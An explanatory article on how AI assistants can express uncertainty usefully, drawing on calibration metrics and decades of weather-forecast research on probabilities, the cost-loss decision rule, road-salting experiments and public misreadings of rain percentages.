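# How AI assistants should communicate uncertainty so that people use it well

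## What does it mean for an AI assistant to express uncertainty well?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in fluent prose, and some of their answers are wrong. An assistant expresses uncertainty when it indicates how likely its answer is to be right. If someone asks whether the town museum opens on Mondays, the assistant might answer flatly, "Yes, it opens on Mondays." It might add a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens the claim, as in "I think it opens on Mondays, but you may want to check." Or it might give a number, as in "There is a 70% chance that it opens on Mondays."

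All three answers lean the same way and may be wrong, but they differ in how much they help someone decide what to do next. At 70%, a person who lives round the corner can walk over, while a person with a two-hour drive would do better to phone first. The flat answer gives neither of them a reason to phone. The hedge gives both a reason but leaves them to guess how strong it is. The number lets each of them weigh the risk of a wasted trip against the effort of a phone call, if the number is reliable.

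### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between how confident a system says it is and how often it is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) give the usual definition in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*: among the answers that a system gives with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are correct. For example, about 80 in 100 answers given at 80% confidence should be right. Nobody can judge calibration from a single answer. If an assistant is 70% confident that a museum is open and it turns out to be shut, that does not show the 70% was wrong, because about 30 in 100 such answers should be wrong.

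Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the specific numbers used. Steyvers and Peters call it sensitivity in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025). A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

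An assistant can have either property without the other. Take three imaginary assistants that answer the same 100 questions and get the same 70 right:

| Assistant | Stated confidence | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Discrimination | Brier score | Wrong answers found by checking the 40 least confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 100 (70 right) | 0 points | 0.50 | 0.21 | 12 of 30, on average |
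| B | 90% on 60 (54 right), 40% on 40 (16 right) | 0 points | 0.79 | 0.15 | 24 of 30 |
| C | 99% on 60 (54 right), 80% on 40 (16 right) | 21 points | 0.79 | 0.22 | 24 of 30 |

Assistant A is perfectly calibrated, but that doesn't help its user find errors. The user knows that about 30 of its 100 answers are wrong, but not which ones. With time to check only 40, the user has to pick them at random and will find about 12 errors. Assistant B is just as well calibrated, but its user can find 24 errors by checking 40 answers, because B expresses doubt mostly about the answers that are likely to be wrong.

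Assistant C sorts its answers exactly as B does but labels them with the wrong numbers. Its "80%" answers are right 40% of the time. A user who took that figure literally might well not check those answers, which contain most of the errors. The average gap in the table, which researchers call expected calibration error, weights each group by its size. The stated confidence is off by 9 points for 60% of the answers and by 40 points for the other 40%, so the average gap is about 21 points.

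The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. B has by far the best score. A scores slightly better than C, so on a single measure an uninformative assistant can score better than one whose doubts are useful but whose stated probabilities are too high.

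Assistant A is like a weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day, whatever the sky looks like. Meteorologists call this a forecast of "climatology". According to the guide to checking forecasts by the World Meteorological Organization's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, such a forecast does not discriminate at all between rainy and dry days. Hedging has a similar fault when an assistant adds "but you may want to check" to every answer, because users can't tell from the phrase which answers are less reliable. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports a similar pattern in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the other models it covers, which used a narrow range of moderate wording however uncertain the underlying figures were.

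Sources disagree about which property matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider discrimination the less useful measure once a system is in use, because it ignores whether the numbers mean what they appear to mean. The WMO guide treats it as a measure of potential usefulness, since a forecaster may be able to correct biased probabilities later. The example of the imaginary assistants suggests that the answer depends on whether the user has a record of the assistant's past answers. Someone with such a record for C can relabel its 80% as 40% and its 99% as 90%, which turns C into B, but no relabelling can do this for A. The person asking about the museum has no such record and needs the numbers to be right from the start. C is also more realistic than A. In results shown by Steyvers and Peters, GPT-3.5, a much older OpenAI model, scored 0.778 for discrimination on multiple-choice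 questions but was overconfident.

### Trust and reliance

Research on how people use confidence figures distinguishes trust from reliance, which everyday speech treats as the same. Trust is an attitude towards an adviser, which researchers usually measure by asking people for ratings. Reliance is whether someone accepts, checks or rejects the advice. Overreliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) relates overreliance and underreliance to the distinction between misuse and disuse of machines in Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 work on automation.

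People's trust in an assistant can differ from how much they rely on it. A traveller may think poorly of a translation app but use it anyway because nothing else is available. Another user may rate an assistant highly because it tends to agree with them, without ever having tested its advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched the research on AI-assisted decisions and found only 22 studies that met their criteria, which included an objective measure of whether people relied on the right advice. They warn that trust ratings do not measure whether people do so.

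Appropriate reliance, as researchers call it, requires people to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. An assistant's stated uncertainty can help them do this, and so can their own knowledge. Counting how often people accept advice doesn't measure whether they do it. Someone who accepts all 100 of assistant A's answers will be right 70 times and overrely 30 times. If the same person accepts every answer from an assistant that is right 95 times in 100, they will overrely only 5 times, even though they have exercised no more judgement.

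Outside the laboratory, reliance is hard to observe. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to sort 368,644 user replies to checkable claims or recommendations, taken from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to contribute. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on without doing either. The records don't show whether these users accepted the answer without question, because they don't capture checks made elsewhere or what anyone did afterwards. To measure overreliance, researchers need to know the right answer and see the user's final decision, which usually requires an experiment.

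### Where an assistant's confidence comes from

Before an assistant can report its confidence, there has to be something to report. Researchers draw on three sources.

**The probabilities it gives to words.** A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole answer:

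$$P(\text{answer}) = P(w_1 \mid q) \times P(w_2 \mid q, w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_n \mid q, w_1, \ldots, w_{n-1})$$

Here *q* is the question, each *w* is a token of the answer and *n* is the number of tokens, so each factor is the probability of one token given the question and the tokens before it. Long answers score low because more fractions are multiplied together, so researchers often adjust for length. A harder problem to remove is that the formula gives the probability of a particular wording, and one claim can be worded in many ways. For example, the model splits its probability between "It opens on Mondays" and "Yes, Monday is a normal opening day", which mean the same thing about the museum. A low probability may therefore reflect the many ways to phrase a claim rather than doubt about the claim itself. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) treats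 this confusion as basic to language models.

A program can estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question ten times, with some randomness in the wording of each reply, and checking how often the answers agree. Nine replies of "open" and one of "closed" suggest more confidence than an even split. To count the votes, the program must decide which replies mean the same thing. One method, from Kuhn and colleagues in 2023, groups two replies together if each logically implies the other, then measures how widely the replies spread over the groups. This accounts for differences in wording, but the model has to produce ten answers to deliver one. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct, since a model that has learned last year's opening hours may repeat them all ten times.

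When asked, an AI assistant can state how confident it is, which researchers call verbalised confidence. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) divides this into explicit numbers and hedges from which readers infer a level of doubt. Verbalised confidence is the only kind most users see, because chat products show the text but hide the model's probabilities.

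The three sources can disagree, and the best one depends on the property being measured. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that once developers have trained a model on human feedback, as they do to make an assistant, the numerical confidence it states on request can be better calibrated than its word probabilities. Steyvers and Peters report that word probabilities tend to discriminate better than stated confidence. These findings are compatible, because stated confidence may match accuracy more closely on average but be less useful for identifying which answers to doubt.

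### Why weather forecasting is the natural comparison

Weather forecasters began giving the public numerical odds decades before anyone could ask a chatbot about museums. In June 1965 George Cressman introduced the probability of precipitation to the US Weather Bureau, now the National Weather Service. The term means the forecast chance that measurable rain falls at a given point in a given period. Ruth and Huntemann (2017), two of the service's own staff, quote Cressman's purpose as informing the public of "the expected error or the uncertainty" in its forecasts. (One of the government's own papers, *The Effect of Varying the Probability Threshold for Mentioning Precipitation* (1973), dates the working system to spring 1966.)

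The proposal assumed that forecasters knew enough to predict probabilities, that their predictions would be reliable, and that the public would understand them after "some brief indoctrination". Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, supported the assumption about reliability when they found that forecasters could produce well-calibrated probabilities. The assumption about the public has less support. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, found that people in five cities interpreted the same percentage in contradictory ways.

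This history is so useful because people checked the forecasts against what happened. Forecasters defined the event as at least 0.01 inch of rain in a 12-hour period, so a rain gauge could show whether it had occurred. Dallavalle and Dagostaro, in *Objective Interpretation of Numerical Weather Prediction Model Output*, describe a national programme that has compared forecasts with observations since 1966. In its early years, staff copied the figures onto punched cards by hand. From 1983, a computer program at each forecast office ran twice a day and stored every forecast with the observed weather. *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984) describes the field as unique in having very large sets of probability forecasts that had been evaluated in detail.

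From a 2022 survey of 1,202 American adults, Lazo (2024) estimates in *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty (CoFU) 2* that the US public looks at weather forecasts roughly 317 billion times a year. The National Research Council's *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty* (2006) complained that most public forecasts still gave a single value with no statement of uncertainty. People had responded by making their own informal estimates of how far to believe them. Readers presumably do much the same with AI answers that don't state any uncertainty.

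The comparison with weather forecasting has three main limits. First, a rain gauge can show whether a forecast of rain was right, but an assistant's answer is often a page of advice with no agreed test of whether it is correct. Second, an assistant's stated confidence may be poorly calibrated, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families. Third, everyone sees the next day's weather, but a person who takes an assistant's advice often never learns whether it was right.

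### Judging uncertainty by what people do

The WMO guide describes three ways a forecast can be good, which Allan Murphy, a pioneer of forecast checking, distinguished in 1993. Consistency is how well the forecast matches the forecaster's own best judgement. Quality is how well it matches what happened. Value is how much it helps someone make a decision. A prediction of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but almost no value, because nobody would have planned for anything else. A model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores badly, yet may still be very useful to the forecaster who has to warn the public. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) evaluates current weather models by the decisions they lead to as well as by their forecast scores.

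The same order of priority suits AI assistants. Calibration and discrimination describe the quality of an assistant's stated confidence, and they matter because of what they let people do. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of errors, next to giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. We can test whether it has that effect by seeing whether people accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting right ones or spending too long on checks. Their trust in the assistant may rise or fall as they do so. A hedge that gets people to phone the museum when they should has worked, even if they like the assistant less. So has a number that gets the neighbour to leave without delay. A warning that makes everybody check all 100 of assistant A's answers will catch all 30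 errors, but the other 70 checks will be unnecessary.

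## Do people make better decisions when they are told the odds?

A road manager told there is a 20% chance of frost still has to decide whether to send out the salt lorries. The figure helps only if the manager knows how high the chance must be for salting to be worth the cost. Meteorologists have had a rule for this since the early twentieth century. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper by Richardson from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, gives its standard form.

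### The cost-loss rule

Suppose salting costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*. A manager who salts pays *C* whatever the weather, while one who doesn't loses *L* if the roads freeze and nothing otherwise.

| | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Salt | *C* | *C* |
| Don't salt | *L* | 0 |

If the probability of frost is *q*, leaving the roads bare costs *qL* per night on average, over many such nights. Salting is therefore the cheaper choice when

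$$C < qL, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad q > \frac{C}{L}$$

The cost-loss ratio, *C*/*L*, is the probability above which the precaution is worth its cost. In the best-known experiments, salting the road costs $1,000 and the penalty for an icy road is $6,000, so the ratio is one-sixth, or 16.7%.

| Chance of frost | Expected cost of salting | Expected cost of not salting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
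| 10% | $1,000 | $600 | Don't salt |
| 25% | $1,000 | $1,500 | Salt |

When there is a 25% chance that salt will be needed, spreading it is the right decision, even though it will turn out to be unnecessary on three nights in four. The rule is hard to follow in practice because on most nights the salt looks like a waste of money.

The probability at which people should act depends on the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss it would prevent. Richardson collects estimates of this ratio, which are about 0.125 for gritting winter roads, 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards. A 10% chance of damaging weather is reason enough for the raisin grower to act, but not for the road manager. A yes-or-no forecast can't serve both, because its issuer must pick one threshold for everybody. In Richardson's example, a deterministic forecast of rain five days ahead gave users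 with a ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, but it gave no benefit to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probabilities from the same centre's forecasting system helped a much wider range of users, because each could apply their own threshold.

The rule assumes that the probabilities are reliable, that the user can put numbers on the consequences, and that only the long-run average matters. A small firm that would go bankrupt from a single $6,000 penalty has good reason to salt at a 10% probability.

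People may still not use odds sensibly when they have them. In decades of psychology experiments, people made systematic errors with probabilities. *Decisions With Uncertainty*, a review of the weather research, points out that this older work compared people's decisions with a rational standard, whereas the weather experiments compare people who have the odds with people who don't. The second comparison is more useful for deciding whether to publish odds, since the public will fall short of the rational standard either way.

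### The first road-salting experiment

The road-salting game comes from *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information in Weather Forecasts* (Roulston, Bolton and colleagues, 2006). In the game, 51 students at Pennsylvania State University ran a road maintenance company for three simulated months of 30 nights each. Every night they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature, decided whether to spend 1,000 tokens on salt, and then learned the actual temperature. The penalty for leaving a freezing road unsalted depended on the next morning's traffic, ranging from 2,000 tokens on a Saturday night to 10,000 on a Wednesday night. The chance of freezing at which salting broke even therefore ranged from 50% down to 10%, so students could not do well by using the same cut-off every night.

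One group of students saw only a single temperature and a general warning that the forecasts were off by about 2°F on average. Another group also saw a margin of error for each night. A third saw the margin of error and the chance of freezing.

The researchers judged each choice by its expected profit, which is what it would earn on average if the same night were repeated many times. Students given a single temperature had an average expected profit of about 14,200 tokens a month, compared with 15,600 for those also given the margin of error and 15,800 for those given the chance of freezing as well. The two better-informed groups also took less risk, measured by how much their profits could be expected to vary. But the three groups actually earned almost the same amount, at 14,500, 14,500 and 14,700 tokens. All the students faced the same 90 nights of weather, so a run of luck affected them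 all alike, and on those nights the better choices happened not to pay off.

Telling students the chance of freezing made no detectable difference when they also had the margin of error. No group received the chance of freezing without the margin, so the experiment couldn't show its effect alone.

### What the odds changed

Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, tested this with 304 students at the University of Washington. Each student made 120 decisions with the $1,000 cost and $6,000 penalty described above, and saw the actual temperature after each one. The experimenters paid real money for good decisions, and a student who made the best choice every night would earn about $5 to $10. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the full tables.

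Every student saw a forecast temperature, such as 35°F. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage ("a 20% chance"), and a third saw it as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). The fourth group saw the temperature and advice from a computer aid, which recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing was 17% or more. These students knew that the aid took the uncertainty and the costs into account, but didn't know its threshold.

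The experimenters also varied the quality of the forecasts. For half the nights, the forecast missed the actual temperature by 3.3°F on average, and for the other half by 6.5°F. Both halves used the same forecast temperatures, but the larger errors made a surprise frost more likely. In the less accurate half, the chance of freezing never fell below 26%, so the best policy was to salt every night. Students who saw just the forecast temperature could detect this only from the growing gap between forecast and outcome.

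| What came with the temperature | Average cost above the best choice, per night | Trust (1 to 5) | Salted needlessly at a 10–16% risk | Failed to salt at a 17–23% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | $223 | 2.58 | 10% | 65% |
| Frequency | $205 | 2.82 | 21% | 54% |
| Advice | $293 | 2.21 | 22% | 51% |
| Nothing | $330 | 2.14 | 30% | 51% |

Telling students the odds cut the cost of their bad decisions by roughly a third, and the choice between a percentage and a frequency made no reliable difference. The odds helped most when the forecasts were poor. On comparable nights when salting was the right choice, students with the odds salted 64% of the time with the better forecasts and 72% with the worse ones, while the rate for students without the odds fell from 63% to 58%. Those without the odds seem to have responded to an unreliable forecast by salting less, even though the risk had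 gone up.

Trust followed a similar pattern, with ratings about half a point higher among students who had the odds than among those who had only the temperature. Trust was still low, and no group reached the midpoint of the scale. It also fell in every group when the forecasts got worse. Students with the odds gave higher ratings throughout, but the drop in their ratings was not measurably smaller. The results therefore support a weaker claim than LeClerc's suggestion that stating the odds protects trust against bad forecasts.

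All these results come from the half of the students who saw the better forecasts first. Among those who started with the worse forecasts, the odds made no significant difference to decisions or to trust. These students also gave the better forecasts an average trust rating of only 2.36 when they finally saw them, against 2.86 from students who had started with them. A bad start apparently left them unwilling to use good information later. This is a serious limit on the headline finding, which accounts of the experiment can easily lose. (The main comparisons also leave out half the nights, because many students had run out of game money by the last month.)

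The last column of the table shows another weakness. Students who had the odds were better at not salting when the risk was low, but when it was just high enough to justify salting, they salted less often than students without the odds. *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (Grounds, 2016) identifies too little salting as the most common error across several experiments with this game. Few of the students could describe a clear cut-off for salting, but those who did put it at about 30% on average in the percentage group and 27 days in 100 in the frequency group. Only 2 of the 155 students who had the odds mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty.

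They came out ahead anyway because mistakes near the threshold cost little. At a 20% chance of frost, leaving the roads bare costs $1,200 on average, compared with $1,000 for treating them. At 45%, it costs $2,700. A person whose cut-off is 30% loses a little money on nights when the chance is just above the threshold, but still avoids the expensive mistakes. The same cut-off would be a far more serious error if the loss were a house or a life, because the threshold would then be far below 30%.

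### Why good advice didn't help

Students who had the computer aid did not do significantly better than those who had only a temperature, even though following the aid every night would have led to the best choice every time. They also trusted the forecasts no more. One likely reason is that the aid often seemed wrong. In the 60 nights with better forecasts, it recommended salting 42 times, but the temperature fell to freezing on only 17 of those nights. On average, students followed the advice for three nights before abandoning it.

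LeClerc then tested whether explaining the advice would make it more effective, in an experiment with 169 new students. Some read how the aid calculated its threshold. Others read why salting pays in the long run even though it is often unnecessary on a given night, with a comparison to tossing a coin. Neither explanation improved the students' expected costs or their trust. The advice alone had a small benefit in this experiment. Near the threshold, students who had it without an explanation made the wrong choice 35% of the time, compared with 41% for students with no advice. LeClerc also cites discouraging field evidence from 2008, when about 40% of residents ignored mandatory evacuation orders as Hurricane Ike approached the US Gulf Coast.

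Advice worked better when people were also told the odds. In an experiment with 178 students, the average expected cost per night, on nights with the better forecasts, was $1,034 for those given advice and a percentage, $1,054 for those given advice and a frequency, and $1,121 for those given only the temperature. The experiment had no group with the odds and no advice, so it can't establish LeClerc's conclusion that the combination produced the best decisions of all. The combination saved $67 to $87 a night compared with the temperature alone. On such nights in the first experiment, the odds alone had saved about $50, but the students and some of the nights analysed were different. *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011), an earlier summary of the series, reports that adding advice to the odds did not improve decisions.

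There is better evidence that the odds add something to advice. In a later experiment on false alarms, students decided better with both than with advice alone. LeClerc attributes this to differences in how much risk people will accept, since a recommendation imposes someone else's threshold on them. That is plausible for a hurricane but less convincing for a game in which everyone faced the same costs and the advice was correctly based on them, so the false alarms may explain more of the result.

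### How strong the wider evidence is

The broadest survey of this research is *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020), a report supported by the US National Weather Service. The team looked for studies that directly tested how probability information affects people's protective decisions, intentions or behaviour. They found 29 weather and climate papers that met their criteria by searching three databases, and another 37 papers in earlier reviews. Following citations to and from those 66 papers brought the total to 327 studies, including many from medicine and other fields. Two researchers scored each study on how well its results would generalise, how well it could show cause and effect, and how close its subject was to weather.

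Their verdict is firm. Nearly all the studies they reviewed on the question found that people with a probabilistic forecast decided better, trusted the information more or understood it better than people with a deterministic one. The journal version, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, which appeared in 2022, concludes that ordinary people can use probabilities and that these generally improve decisions, provided that forecasters present them well. (How to word them is a separate question, on which the review has much to say.)

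The support for this verdict is narrower than the figure of 327 studies suggests. Many of those studies compare ways of presenting a risk and don't test whether people do better with odds than without. Ripberger and colleagues cite 15 studies for the claim that probabilistic forecasts work better than deterministic ones, and Susan Joslyn is an author of at least eight of them. The report also groups better decisions with higher trust and better understanding, which are different outcomes, and it gives no average size for the benefit. The direction of the effect looks dependable, but its size in ordinary life is much less certain.

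Most of the experiments described so far used university students, who may be more comfortable with numbers than the public. *The Met Office Weather Game* (Stephens, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2019) instead tested different forecast formats with an online game open to anyone. According to the Winton Centre, a risk communication centre at Cambridge University, the extra information about uncertainty improved decisions and caused no confusion when the single-value forecast was enough to decide on.

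Grounds ran three further road-salting studies to see who benefits from being told the odds. People who were better with numbers used the odds better, but no group did substantially worse with them. The more numerate people also tended to make better decisions in every forecast format, which suggests that their advantage comes partly from strategy and not only from reading the forecast. *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (Joslyn, 2021) also reports that the benefits don't depend on higher education.

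The small stakes are a more serious limitation. A student gambling with a few dollars of prize money has much less to fear than a family deciding whether to leave home before a flood, so the game can't show whether fear would make people use the odds more carefully or ignore them.

For AI assistants, the most important limit of these experiments is that the stated odds were accurate. Both research teams generated each night's temperature from the same distribution that produced the stated probability, so frost followed a 20% forecast about 20% of the time. If a stated 10% had meant 30%, a student who followed the cost-loss rule would have left the roads bare, at an average cost of $1,800 instead of the $1,000 cost of treating them. A student who ignored the odds might have done better. The experiments show that people can benefit from reliable probabilities, but an unreliable probability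 does more harm the more closely people follow it.

### When to check an AI answer

The cost-loss rule carries over to AI answers if checking takes the place of salting. The cost is the time or money spent on the check, and the loss is whatever happens if the user acts on a wrong answer. The user should check when

$$\text{chance that the answer is wrong} > \frac{\text{cost of checking}}{\text{cost of an error}}$$

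A traveller asks an assistant two questions, and it replies "I'm 85% sure" to both, so each answer has a 15% chance of being wrong.

The traveller first asks which tram goes to a restaurant. Checking the answer would take five minutes and taking the wrong tram would waste 20, so the threshold for checking is a 5/20, or 25%, chance of error. The chance here is 15%, which is below that, so the traveller should get on the tram without checking. Doing so wastes three minutes on average, less than the five minutes checking would take.

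The other question is whether the traveller needs a visa, and the assistant says no. The traveller would pay $10 to avoid reading the embassy's website, but a mistake would mean losing an $800 flight. Checking is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 10/800, or 1.25%. At a 15% chance, relying on the answer without checking costs $120 on average, so the traveller should check.

The assistant was equally confident both times, and the right response depended on facts it may not have known, such as the price of the flight. Like a weather forecaster who answers only yes or no, an assistant that only says "you should verify this" has to guess the user's threshold. If it attaches the warning to every answer that might be wrong, it will also produce many false alarms, which may be what led the students to give up on good advice.

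Giving a number leaves the decision to the user, but the salting results suggest that users will go wrong when the threshold for checking is low. Checking is often easy and mistakes are sometimes very serious, so an important answer can be worth checking even when the chance of error is only a few per cent. A person who sees "85% sure" may feel that a 15% risk is too small to bother about, much as the students did with a 20% chance of frost. The visa question also requires the assistant's stated confidence to be very accurate. The traveller could safely skip the check only if the assistant was more than 98.75% sure and that figure was accurate. An error of one or two percentage points could lead the traveller to the wrong decision, though it would make no difference to the tram question.

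The calculation assumes that checking always catches the error. Salt works that way in the game, but a check can fail. If it catches only a fraction *d* of errors, the user pays for the check and still suffers some of the losses, and the rule becomes

$$\text{chance that the answer is wrong} > \frac{\text{cost of checking}}{d \times \text{cost of an error}}$$

Checking the embassy website would reveal nearly every mistake, so the visa threshold stays close to 1.25%. If the traveller instead spent the same effort on travel blogs, which mostly repeat the outdated rule that misled the assistant, the check would reveal only one error in 20, and the threshold would rise to 25%. When the assistant is "85% sure", the chance of an error is only 15%, so checking the blogs isn't worth the effort.

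## What do people think a stated percentage refers to?

To work out a 15% risk of error, the traveller with the visa question had to read "85% sure" as the chance that the answer was right. People don't always read percentages that way. Weather researchers have studied the problem since at least the 1970s, because many people who hear "a 30% chance of rain" expect rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the day.

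### What a 30% chance of rain means

Under the National Weather Service's definition, a 30% chance of rain today means that a rain gauge anywhere in the forecast area, such as in your garden, has a 30% chance of collecting measurable rain. The percentage doesn't measure how long or how heavily it would rain.

A forecaster can arrive at the figure by multiplying two judgements, as the National Weather Service's *Explaining "Probability of Precipitation"* set out in 2008:

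$$\text{PoP} = C \times A$$

Here *C* is the forecaster's confidence that rain will fall somewhere in the area, and *A* is the share of the area that will get wet if it does. Very different days can produce the same 30%:

| Type of day | Confidence in rain somewhere | Share of area it would cover | Chance at any one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered showers, certain to form | 100% | 30% | 30% |
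| A band of rain that may not arrive | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| A broad front that will probably miss | 30% | 100% | 30% |

For someone who stays at home, the risk of rain is the same on all three days. A courier who drives all over the area will very probably run into a shower on the first day but has only a 30% chance of running into any rain on the last. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *Problematic Perceptions of Probability of Precipitation* quotes a meteorologist who compares moving around to buying more raffle tickets.

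The formula also shows why people are tempted to read a 30% chance of rain as "30% of the area". That reading is correct on the day of scattered showers, and over many days with a reliable 30% forecast, rain covers 30% of the area on average. But expecting that coverage every time is a mistake, because it treats a chance of rain as a certainty that rain will fall somewhere.

Not every forecaster uses this formula. The National Weather Service has dropped it from its page, which now gives only the chance of measurable rain at the forecast point. *Not as gloomy as we thought* (Juanchich and Sirota, 2018) says that forecasters now derive the figure mainly from the share of computer simulations in which it rains, and that they don't all agree on a method.

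### How people misread it

*Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Murphy, Lichtenstein et al., 1980) distinguished two mistakes that earlier surveys had treated as one. People might misunderstand the probability (what "30%" means) or the event (what has to happen for the forecast to come true). The study surveyed 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, most of them students.

Most respondents understood the probability itself. When asked what an 80% forecast means, 90% chose the right answer. For a 20% forecast, 65% did, and another 21% chose an answer that was wrong only because it said "exactly" 2 times in 10. Far fewer understood which event the probability referred to. Only 39% knew that a 30% forecast gives the chance of rain at any one point in the area, while 56% thought it gave the chance of rain somewhere in the area. When the forecast called precipitation "likely"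 instead of giving a number, 28% identified the event correctly. The difference from 39% was not significant, but the result did not support the meteorologists who wanted to drop percentages because the public didn't understand them.

In the autumn of 2002, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked 750 people in public places in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. The choices were rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of "the days like tomorrow", which is the correct answer. The region and time answers were far more popular than in Eugene, where hardly anyone chose them.

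| City | People asked | Rain probabilities in the mass media | Most popular reading | Share choosing "days" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | Since 1965 | Days | About two-thirds |
| Amsterdam | 117 | Since 1975 | Time | Between a fifth and a third |
| Berlin | 219 | Since the late 1980s | Time | Between a fifth and a third |
| Milan | 203 | Only on the internet | Time | Between a fifth and a third |
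| Athens | 108 | None | Time | Between a fifth and a third |

In all four European cities, people most often picked "days" as the worst of the three answers. One person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd". Others had their own interpretations, such as that three in ten meteorologists expected rain, or that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

Familiarity with the forecasts helped little. People in Amsterdam had had them for 27 years, yet a far smaller share chose the right answer than in New York. Across individuals, the share of life spent with such forecasts had a correlation of only 0.2 with choosing the right answer. Official explanations may have made matters worse. The Dutch weather service's website paired chances of 10–30% with the phrase "almost nowhere", which suggests that the percentage refers to area.

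Joslyn and two colleagues found similar confusion in three experiments with more than 450 students, which they published in 2009. In the first, according to the University of Washington, students saw a forecast and were asked how much of the time it would rain and over how much of the region. The correct answer to both questions was that the forecast didn't give this information, and 43% got both right, compared with 52% in the third experiment. Students made fewer errors when the forecast also gave the chance of *no* rain, perhaps because this made it clearer that rain wasn't certain.

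Misreading the forecast seems to have had only a small effect on what people did. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked how high the chance of rain would have to be before people took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56% among those who chose "days", 54% for "time" and 51% for "region". The students who misread the forecast in Joslyn's first experiment were also more likely to plan on a hooded jacket or an umbrella. Both results fit the idea that people who think rain is certain take more care, but a five-point difference is much smaller than you would expect if they really believed rain was certain. Some of them may have picked a definition when a researcher asked for one but still treated 30% as "probably not".

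### Does simpler wording solve the problem?

Juanchich and Sirota suspected that the tests made people look more confused than they were. "Days like tomorrow" is an odd phrase, and people may reject an answer because they find it hard to picture. The researchers asked 92 Americans to rate five possible meanings of a 30% forecast. The "days" answer was rated lowest for ease of understanding, usefulness and correctness, and 34% called it absolutely incomprehensible.

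Another 114 Americans then answered a question whose new correct answer was that rain will fall "according to 30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts". This time 59% chose correctly. Excluding those who wrote in their own answer, the figure was 67%, compared with 53% in an earlier study that used the "days" wording with people from the same online panel. On a separate question, 73% recognised that it might not rain at all.

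The improvement is real, but the results may overstate how many people understood. In a pilot test with 121 people, 29% thought the new wording referred to a set of forecasters, and the main question did not offer an answer about forecasters. Someone who believed that three meteorologists in ten expected rain could therefore have picked the "correct" answer. The participants were also younger and better educated than Americans in general.

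In *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change*, Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig (2020) surveyed a representative sample of 1,004 people in Germany and worded the correct answer plainly, as rain "on 30 percent of the days for which this forecast is issued". Only a fifth chose it, according to the Max Planck Society's *How well do Germans understand weather risks?* The wording of the test explains some of the apparent confusion, at least among Americans, but clear wording alone is not enough for people to recognise the correct definition.

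### Is the trouble with the probability or the event?

People mostly have trouble identifying the event a percentage refers to. They can easily turn 30% into "3 in 10", and many did so in the open questions, but they often can't say 3 in 10 of what.

However, some confusion about the event matters more than other confusion. Someone who thinks a forecast covers the whole town rather than one garden still knows that it may stay dry, but someone who expects rain for 30% of the day no longer sees any uncertainty. This second error is also a misunderstanding of probability, even if the person can do the arithmetic. About a quarter of the Americans in Juanchich and Sirota's second study were sure of rain somewhere or at some time, and the German survey suggests that the proportion can be much higher. A farmer who takes a 20% chance of rain to mean certain rain over a fifth of the region might put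 off a harvest for no good reason.

Murphy and colleagues wanted forecasters to explain the event better. Gigerenzer and colleagues thought that would not be enough, because a forecast for "any one particular point" still doesn't specify which cases the percentage refers to. They wanted forecasters to state the reference class, the set of cases a probability is about, which for rain is the set of days with the same forecast. The two proposals are compatible, since a person needs to know both what would count as rain and what the 30% is a percentage of.

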